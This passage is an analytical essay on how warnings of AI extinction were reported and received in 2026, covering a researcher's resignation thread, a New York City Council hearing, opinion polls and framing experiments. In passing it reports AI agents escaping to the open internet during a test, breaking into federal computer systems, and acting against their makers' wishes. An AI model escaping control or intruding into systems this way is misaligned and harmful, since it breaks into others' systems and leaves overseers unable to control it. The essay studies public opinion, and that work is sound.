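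Marcus makes a related charge, that warnings of doom have made the leading companies richer because investors put in billions more after each one. He doesn't show that investors were responding to the warnings rather than to better products. If he is right, people who fear extinction may have voiced their fears in a harmful way, but that wouldn't make the fears false. His other complaint is more relevant to the table's last row. He says he has never seen anyone from this camp explain with any sophistication how a superintelligent AI with a motive to harm us would manage to kill every human being, and that Coxon hadn't tried.

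### The attacks on Coxon

Marcus also defended Coxon against attacks on his character by people "apparently on the right." One thread portrayed him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Someone else called him an entry-level employee, though he had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years. The press both understated and overstated his seniority. Ball called him a "junior researcher," while the headline of Italiano (2026), *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, called him a top one. "Pretraining researcher" would have been more informative than either, because it indicates that he knew how companies make models more capable but didn't specialize in controlling them.

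The dispute over how long Coxon worked at Anthropic is a little more relevant. Marcus saw false claims about it and suspected they came from an inaccurate profile written by AI. paddo gives a stay of four months and a start in July, which don't fit together, and reports that critics say six weeks. On any of these accounts, Coxon knew OpenAI far better than Anthropic, so his description of Anthropic depends more on the colleagues who confirmed it.

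Critics also found signs of planning. *The Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo takes this for an ordinary press embargo, in which a reporter gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. The planning suggests that Coxon wanted attention, as most people who issue public warnings do. Others tried to connect him to fellowships funded by safety advocates. Such a connection could help explain his views, but not why Hubinger, Marks and Benton agreed with him while they still worked at Anthropic.

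Coxon reportedly left before his first Anthropic shares vested, and he said he was quitting the industry. These sacrifices are some evidence that his warning was sincere, though it also made him famous.

### How "could" became a deadline

In his thread, Coxon reported that some lab employees believe AI "could" kill everyone by 2030. Someone who puts the chance of that at 0.5% can say this, and so can someone who puts it at 90%. Italiano's headline had Coxon saying that the labs "believe AI can 'Kill Us All' by 2030," which attributed the employees' view to their companies. Marcus's title denies a much stronger claim than the one in the thread, the prediction that AI "is going to kill all humans by 2030."

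The title refers to Coxon's interview with Anderson Cooper on September 9, in which, by Marcus's account, he said humans might not be here in five years. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summarized him as saying that we don't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "yet." Both can be fair accounts of the same conversation, if Coxon thinks present models can't kill everyone but their successors might. A viewer who saw only one of them would have been either terrified or reassured. On CBS he compared the development of AI to *The Terminator*, according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026). The comparison probably didn't encourage viewers to consider how likely such an outcome is.

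Hubinger's number doesn't support a deadline of 2030 either, because it covers a decade. Combining it with Coxon's date produces an estimate that neither man gave. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger said "more than 10%," so the figure could be higher, and he may expect most of the danger to come early or late.

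In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) used the case to advise editors. He points out that putting a date on extinction is an additional claim, because someone who predicts dangerous capabilities by 2030 hasn't yet argued that companies will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard, and that they will kill everyone by then. He wants editors to keep words like "could" in headlines and to tell readers near the top whether a warning rests on an experiment, a forecast or a hypothetical scenario. He also warns against declaring AI harmless because it has no human feelings.

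### Lawmakers respond

Lawmakers reacted more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report from September 10. Democrats led the calls for new rules, but some Republicans joined them. Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked the House speaker to convene a special session on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who had blocked an AI liability bill in 2023, called the thread "scary as hell." He said he was working on legislation about catastrophic risks with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

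The push for AI regulation began before Coxon's thread, though the thread may have made it more urgent. Thune told Reuters in July that work on his bill was already well under way, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules the day after Coxon resigned, but it cited the danger of AI speeding up its own development, and some of OpenAI's own agents had recently gone rogue.

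President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax." In late September he signed an agreement with the companies. Its steps were voluntary, and it largely let the companies police themselves. Congress had not passed a federal AI safety law by early December.

### The New York hearing

New York City got to a hearing faster. On October 5 all 51 members of the City Council met as a single committee for the first time since 2022, to discuss ten bills on AI. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and 106 people spoke, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had said in September that the city wasn't trying to stifle innovation. According to the headline of Gioino's *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (2026), the city still wanted to be the "AI capital of the world."

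Coxon testified voluntarily. He told the council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs," and that this "could end in human extinction." In September he had mostly reported what his colleagues believed, but now he gave his own estimate of the chance of losing control. He gave no date and no probability for extinction. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) also quotes his complaint that the companies move fast, break things and fix them later, an approach he had seen firsthand and said works for a photo-sharing app but not for AI.

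The council subpoenaed two other former insiders. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that Alex Turner, whose theorem on power-seeking Thorstad criticized, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Turner had recently left Google DeepMind. He said he had sent its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop a deal with the Pentagon, which Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. Turner had first-hand experience of these events, but his estimate of the chance of a takeover is a personal judgment, as Coxon's and Hubinger's are.

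Daniel Kokotajlo told the council that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had reached the open internet during an internal test. He had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so on this point he was in much the same position as any well-informed outsider. His claim may well be true, and the company's logs could confirm it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent policy staff, and Anthropic also sent the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. After Menin's office warned of subpoenas, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend. SpaceXAI did not attend despite being subpoenaed, and Menin planned to take it to court. When she asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable." Menin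 called the answer "flippant at best."

I think Dwyer was partly right. She said that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control, and a company can't meet that standard by quoting a low number. But the number matters to a government deciding how much to give up for safety. In the earlier example, a pause was worthwhile at 10% but not at 1%. Menin might have learned more by asking whether OpenAI had an extremely strong case that people could control its newest model, and whether the council could read that case.

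The ten bills address smaller questions. One would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances. Another would require outsiders to validate some systems before anyone deploys them in the city, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Menin's own bill would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the resulting fines. They would be paid only if the city established a violation, so the chance to profit need not make them less credible. The bill would reward evidence of what companies do, which is what insiders can best provide, rather than forecasts of extinction.

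The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, also testified at the hearing and urged the council to address harms that AI already causes in the city (EPIC, 2026). On November 12 the council passed a separate Menin bill banning surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to decide what each customer pays. Tissera (2026), in *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*, reports that Menin rejected objections from companies including Uber. The council appears not to have voted on the ten AI bills by early December.

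### Why polls give such different figures

At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters in a poll less than four months earlier thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. These two figures don't show that alarm nearly tripled over the summer, because the first measures concern about a possible threat and the second measures belief that extinction is likely.

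The polling company YouGov has asked about concern more consistently since April 2023, and its figures have moved much less. In a September poll described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), people rated the size of the risk rather than their concern about it.

| Pollster or outlet | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
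| YouGov | April 2023 | At least somewhat likely that AI will do so | 44% |
| YouGov | March 2025 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% |
| YouGov | June 2025 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Likely that AI will cause human extinction | 27% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | AI is one of my top two issues | 6% |
| The Express Tribune | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About 67% |
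| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The poll results vary partly because people can worry about something they consider unlikely. Suppose 27% of the public put the chance of extinction from AI above one half, 46% put it between 1% and one half, and 27% put it below 1%. If people call an event "likely" when its chance is above one half, and feel concerned about extinction when its chance is above 1%, then 27% will say extinction is likely, 73% will say they are concerned, and both polls will be accurate.

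This can't be the full explanation, because YouGov's 2023 poll got nearly the same result for concern (46%) and likelihood (44%). "At least somewhat likely" is easy to agree with, which probably helps explain why 44% is so far above the 27% in The Argument's poll. Quinnipiac's question was also easy to agree with, because an AI could threaten human survival without ending it, as nuclear weapons have since the Cold War.

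People also seem to form some of these opinions while answering. Early in the 2023 poll, YouGov asked about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were concerned. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried about nuclear extinction should also be worried about extinction in general. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more probable than the general event that includes it. By naming AI, a pollster probably creates some of the concern the poll measures. Of the nine possible causes of extinction in the same poll, AI ranked fifth for concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

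Wording made less difference when YouGov tested it directly. It randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question included the open letter and its fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. With about 333 people per version, chance could produce a gap of about seven points, so the test could have missed a modest effect. A much larger poll a few days earlier had found 69% support using exactly the same words as the letter version. The eight-point drop must have come from something other than wording, such as the date, the sample or the questions that came before.

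The lowest figure in the table, 6%, is the share of voters who chose AI as a top issue. About 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't choose AI, and only about 2% thought it likely and did choose AI. Most of the 6% therefore didn't expect extinction and presumably cared more about something else, such as jobs. The Argument's headline that voters "don't care" is a little unfair, because respondents could name only two issues, and someone who fears extinction in 20 years may still put this month's rent first.

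Headlines can distort a poll result even when the question is clear. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll and reports that most Americans accept that AI could destroy humanity. People can accept that without being terrified, as most do with nuclear weapons.

### Trust, misuse and party

Quinnipiac also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that only 3% had a lot. People who distrust the leaders may still believe their warnings. A person can believe Amodei when he says AI is dangerous and still not trust him to put safety ahead of his company. That would fit the poll's finding that 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. The voluntary agreement that Trump had signed with the companies included no such standards.

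The 73% who were concerned about human survival didn't all share Coxon's worry that people will lose control of AI. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. People had to choose one, so many of the 52% may fear both. But someone who mainly fears terrorists using a chatbot might favor tight control of AI by a few companies. Coxon would object, because he doesn't think private companies should make these decisions alone.

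Coxon also wanted to go further than most people did. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, the option closest to his temporary ban, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The clearest long-term change is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar split between parties later that month, when 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of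 Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

If the gap keeps growing, people may start to judge experts on AI by their politics, as participants did in the study of climate scientists that Anderson cites. The attempt to expose Coxon as a Democratic operative suggests that some already do. Some Republican politicians, such as Cruz and Luna, hadn't followed Trump in dismissing the danger, but they may find it harder to support a strict law if their voters come to see AI safety as a liberal cause.

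### Did the thread change opinion?

None of these polls can isolate the effect of Coxon's thread, because people who became more worried in September could have been reacting to other news. In the same weeks, Americans learned that AI agents had broken into computer systems, including those of several federal agencies (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Four days after the thread, the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace. Quinnipiac introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents."

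The partisan gap doesn't show that the resignation changed opinion, because it could have opened at any time between 2023 and 2026. Concern also changes without a viral resignation. YouGov's figure rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, a change only slightly larger than sampling error would explain.

A pollster who asked the same question every day could compare the answers from September 7 and September 9, before much else had happened. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of Coxon's warning from the effect of the incidents, because he had raised OpenAI's runaway agents himself, and some people may have first heard about them from him.

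Answers to the only question Quinnipiac is known to have repeated show little sign of a large shift. In late September, after the thread, the interviews and the break-ins, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March.

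## Experiments on how news and messages about AI danger are framed

Unlike the polls around Coxon's resignation, an experiment can isolate the effect of a warning if researchers show it to randomly chosen people and compare their answers with those of people who didn't see it. A few researchers have done this with warnings about AI, and their results are easier to interpret alongside a description of what people already see in the news.

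### What the news covers and whom it quotes

In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon (2026) searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets and found that AI appeared in about 10% of their stories from January 2025 to June 2026, compared with about 2% for climate change.

Extinction was a small part of the coverage in the years before that. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to summarize the harms in each article and sort them into categories. It found 16,312 articles that reported a harm:

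| Kind of risk | Share of these articles |
|---|---|
| Society, such as lost jobs, deception and election interference | 50.6% |
| Law and rights, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Thinking and mental health, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Harmful content | 8.3% |
| Existential risk, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environment | 1.9% |

The existential row contains about 1,180 articles, fewer than 3% of the 42,853 articles on AI that the researchers could download. This figure is rough because paywalls and dead links kept them from downloading most of the articles they found, and the language model often chose a different category from the human coders.

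Existential risk appeared in 9% of the European and Middle Eastern articles and was rarest in Africa, where 55.6% of articles reported harms to society. Across all countries, right-leaning outlets reported it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

The same three researchers found in a study of six countries that American outlets also differed in what they meant by an unsafe AI (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*). Right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that might wipe out humanity, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots whose crude safeguards users could easily break. Both also worried about misuse, but right-leaning outlets feared that the government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-leaning ones feared that others would use it to promote the far right.

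This pattern doesn't match the recent polls, in which liberals worry more than conservatives about AI ending humanity. The articles stop in October 2024, so the outlets may have changed since. People's worry may also depend little on how often their preferred outlets mention a danger.

Reporters rely heavily on the industry for quotations. In *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies, according to Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organizations. Several articles called people inside the industry "AI experts," while one called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert." Some of this imbalance is natural, since many AI stories are business stories. British outlets showed a similar pattern in 2018, when a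 third of the AI articles in six outlets relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

*OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), by the media-monitoring firm Carma, reports that Sam Altman accounted for 33% of the coverage of AI leaders in 2025 and Elon Musk for 27%. Dario Amodei, who warned more often than most of his competitors, accounted for 4%.

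Heavy use of industry sources probably makes everyday coverage more positive. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American newspapers, found a cautious tone overall, but a more positive one in articles where the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Coverage can also be dramatic. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate impacts as a common theme in the three newspapers it covered.

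Reporters and their sources also disagree about what AI is. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found continuing debates over how to build AI, whether it is a passive tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow it down. The AI experts in Field's survey were similarly split over whether AI is a tool. A reader who already holds one of these views may find an extinction warning obvious or absurd before hearing any argument for it.

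### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of extinction warnings say the warnings distract from the harm AI already does. *Big Bang, Low Bar* responds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." The House of Lords made a similar complaint about policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article adds that when wealthy countries treat extinction as the most important risk, they can overlook people in poorer countries whom AI is already hurting.

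The argument depends on the assumption that attention is limited and that attention to extinction reduces attention to other AI harms. It could instead reduce attention to subjects unrelated to AI, or a reader who learns that AI may be dangerous in one way could become more alert to its other dangers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterward.

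The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with opening sentences, on AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. The control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. They rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upward because they tested 69 hypotheses, and without an adjustment, three or four would be expected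 to pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance alone.

| Rating | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 (p below 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–10) | Not measured | +0.31 (p = 0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–10) | Not measured | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
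| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The catastrophe headlines raised people's average rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. That is about what you would see if 28 in every 100 people moved up one point. The effect is modest, but participants had read only five headlines.

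Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose. In every group, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing present harms. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they took "existential" literally, since extinction would be far worse than biased hiring software.

The only sign of distraction came from the May experiment, where the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points. The fall narrowly missed the adjusted significance threshold, and the larger June experiment didn't replicate it. June's result has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

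These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence against the Lords' version of the claim, because participants could rate every danger a 10, whereas editors have limited space on the front page and legislative committees have limited days for hearings. To test that version, researchers would have to follow editors and legislators, for example by counting bills on deepfakes or discrimination before and after a burst of extinction news. In one encouraging case, the New York City Council banned surveillance pricing five weeks after hearing Coxon testify about extinction.

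Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" His results support the view that ordinary readers can worry about both current and apocalyptic risks, but they don't show that governments will find time and money for both.

### The Seismic Foundation's message test

Campaigners want to know which topics will get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to get the public involved in AI policy.

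Each person answered 15 questions. A question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. This method, maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving everything a high rating. In its simplest form, a message's score is

$$\frac{\text{times chosen as most compelling} - \text{times chosen as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Of the six themes, jobs scored highest and children scored almost as high. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was lowest or second-lowest for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

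The ranking measures how compelling people find each message compared with the others, not what they believe. Every answer adds a point to one message and takes a point from another, so the scores average about zero however persuasive the messages are. Someone who finds all 18 messages alarming, but the ones about extinction slightly less so, will choose extinction as least compelling whenever it appears. Someone who thinks extinction is likely might also prefer a message about jobs because they think voters can do more about jobs. Poll results fit this possibility, since most voters who thought extinction likely still didn't choose AI as a top issue.

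The test is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, because a headline about catastrophe can make people more worried about catastrophe even if they choose a message about jobs over it when they have to pick one.

No one measured whether people acted, either. In focus groups, participants cared about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a problem for a campaign that wants them to call their representatives. Three messages per theme are also very few. One sentence about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the score for the whole mental health theme, and better sentences about extinction might have raised the score for that theme.

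In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries and picked out jobs and relationships as promising themes. The October test was meant to validate this approach, and Trippenbach and colleagues also wrote the messages. But they believe that extinction is a serious risk, so they had no obvious wish to see that theme come last.

They hope that people angry about AI's effects on jobs or children will demand safety tests, outside audits and liability rules, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single environmental agenda. They admit it might not work, because legislators could respond with something narrow, such as an age limit for chatbots.

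MIRI's Gretta Duleba rejected this kind of strategy, which may reduce trust in campaigners. A campaigner can honestly say that AI threatens jobs while being more worried about extinction, but people who later discover the larger worry may feel manipulated. The Seismic Foundation has at least published its reasoning.

Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about things outside their own experience. They acknowledge that nobody had directly tested these explanations on AI warnings. They also cite Google searches for "AI extinction," which peaked around the one-sentence statement of May 2023 but stayed far below the searches for "AI suicide" that followed news of teenagers' deaths.

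Ten months after the paper appeared, Coxon's thread went viral and senators were discussing extinction. This counts against the idea that most people will tune out such a warning, but it doesn't refute the ranking, because people can pay attention to a warning without being mobilized by it. The thread also had support that a sentence in a survey lacks, including a named insider, colleagues who confirmed his account, and recent news of AI agents breaking into computer systems.

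News of an incident at Hugging Face may have mattered most in focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in the summer of 2026 (Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026)). The scripts began with people's current worries about AI before moving on to catastrophe. The first script cited Musk, Altman and Amodei, and participants dismissed much of it as conjecture. For the next round, the firm replaced the references to the three men with an account of the incident, which most participants hadn't heard of. Many were horrified, and warnings about the future no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

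Focus groups are small, and Engagious didn't assign people to the scripts at random, so its findings aren't proof. But they suggest a way to reconcile the Seismic Foundation's result with what happened in September. People may be less resistant to the subject of extinction than to a danger with no example, and by September they had an example of AI acting against its makers' wishes. Kahneman and Klein might approve of preferring experience to prediction, but one incident of lost control is still weak evidence that AI will kill everyone, even if it makes a message more persuasive.

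### Fear, hope and single articles

An experiment with 1,200 Americans tested warnings about AI that appealed to fear, to hope or to both against a control condition. The appeal to fear raised people's estimates of the risk the most. All the appeals increased support for regulation, but the appeal to hope increased it most, because it also made people more confident that regulation would work. The appeal to fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

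The earlier pause example shows why hope might work better than fear. In that example, a pause was worthwhile if the risk multiplied by the share of it that a pause would remove came to more than 2%. Someone who puts the risk at 6% and thinks a pause would remove a quarter of it gets 1.5%, so they would reject a pause. They would support one if a frightening message raised their estimate of the risk to 9%, or if a hopeful message raised their estimate of the share removed to a half. A message that frightens people and also convinces them that nothing can be done might raise the first estimate and lower the second, leaving their support for a pause unchanged.

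Most other tests simply surveyed people before and after they read or watched something. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about such risks, showed each of 500 American and Dutch people one of ten news items. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

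In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven items, with 50 people seeing each item. One of the items was Yudkowsky's op-ed in *TIME*, published weeks earlier.

| Item | Average rise in estimated extinction risk (points) | Average rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's op-ed in *TIME* | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
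| *The Economist* | About 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | About 8 | 0.7 |
| Barten and Yampolskiy's article in *TIME* | About 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | About 4 | 0.9 |

This is the most direct evidence of how the op-ed affected its readers, and it suggests that the op-ed raised their estimates at least as much as any other item did. But it didn't make them more concerned than the other items did. Perhaps its confident prediction gave people a higher number to repeat without making them feel any worse.

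Groups of 50 are too small to support many further conclusions. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 8 points between two groups, which is more than the gap between the two *TIME* articles. Neither round had a control group. People who answer a question about extinction, read an article about it and then get the same question again can guess which way their answer is supposed to move. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has the same weakness. Unlike Coppock and his colleagues, the Observatory didn't check whether its effects lasted.

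In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans to read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic and other severe AI risks. They used this "Doomsday" condition to check that reading could change opinions in a single session. They reported Bayes factors, likelihood ratios that compare a change in opinions with no change.

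The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for a more negative view of AI's effect on society and 37 for less confidence in safety testing. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The result was inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to what Coxon and Yudkowsky warn about.

Part of the reason may be that the researchers asked the same question about society before and after the reading, but changed their questions about control and safety testing. Using different questions makes small changes in opinion harder to detect and can create false ones. The result on society is therefore the most reliable of the three, though none of them includes a comparison with people who read something else.

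The other 718 participants read about chatbots or recommendation systems in ordinary or humanlike language. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands "how they think," while the ordinary version referred to the mechanisms behind the models. The wording made little or no difference to participants' opinions. Writers who say that an AI "wants" or "thinks" may mislead people in the long run, but a single reading seems to have little effect. The claims a text made about AI appear to have mattered more than whether it made AI sound human.

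### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Nobody appears to have published results from a randomized experiment that attributes the same extinction warning to an academic, a company leader, a former employee and an author without credentials. There is little evidence on the effect of the messenger, and few related experiments. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI. Only about 31 of them (12.4%) used survey experiments, and almost none dealt with artificial general intelligence.

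The Existential Risk Observatory found that items from more trusted outlets tended to raise awareness more. More than 80% of participants placed some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *TIME*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But each outlet supplied a different item, so the effect of an outlet's reputation can't be separated from the effect of the item's content. When a CNN video did especially well in the earlier round, one reader credited the fame of Stephen Hawking, who appeared in it, and another credited the smooth delivery of the writer James Barrat.

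*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* has the same problem. Field randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or one from a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. The writers differ in standing, but the passages also differ in content, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The experts' views barely changed whichever passage they read.

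Some researchers have varied the source more carefully. Zhang (2026), in *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an April 2026 experiment on 635 Chinese adults. It attributed information about AI risks to scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI, and measured how credible people found the information and how much they feared AI. It also varied how visible the risk was, so there were only about 53 people for each combination of source and visibility. Another experiment, with 2,142 Americans in 2025, compared a scientist with a journalist as the source, but the information was about AI's effect on the environment. Neither experiment tested a former employee or an author without credentials as a source.

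A scientific title may carry less weight on AI than on other subjects. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, surveyed American adults from 2023 to 2025 and found that they viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. These doubts may lead people to discount anything an AI scientist says, or they may make a warning more convincing because it comes from someone in a field people consider reckless.

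The Engagious focus groups are also suggestive, since the message worked better without the names of three famous company leaders. But the firm added the incident when it removed the names. To separate the effects of these changes, researchers could randomly assign people to see a message with the leaders, the incident, both or neither.

A similar experiment could show how much *TIME*'s label mattered. Researchers could print the op-ed's argument with no author note, with "decision theorist," with "AI researcher," or with a note that the author is self-taught and that most AI researchers put the risk much lower. For a good chance of detecting an effect half as large as that of Hoes and Gilardi's catastrophe headlines, they would need roughly 1,100 people for each version, assuming that answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1.1. They should also ask readers what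 they think a decision theorist does. If readers who saw that label were more convinced and also believed that decision theorists build or test AI systems, the label would be persuasive because it misled them.
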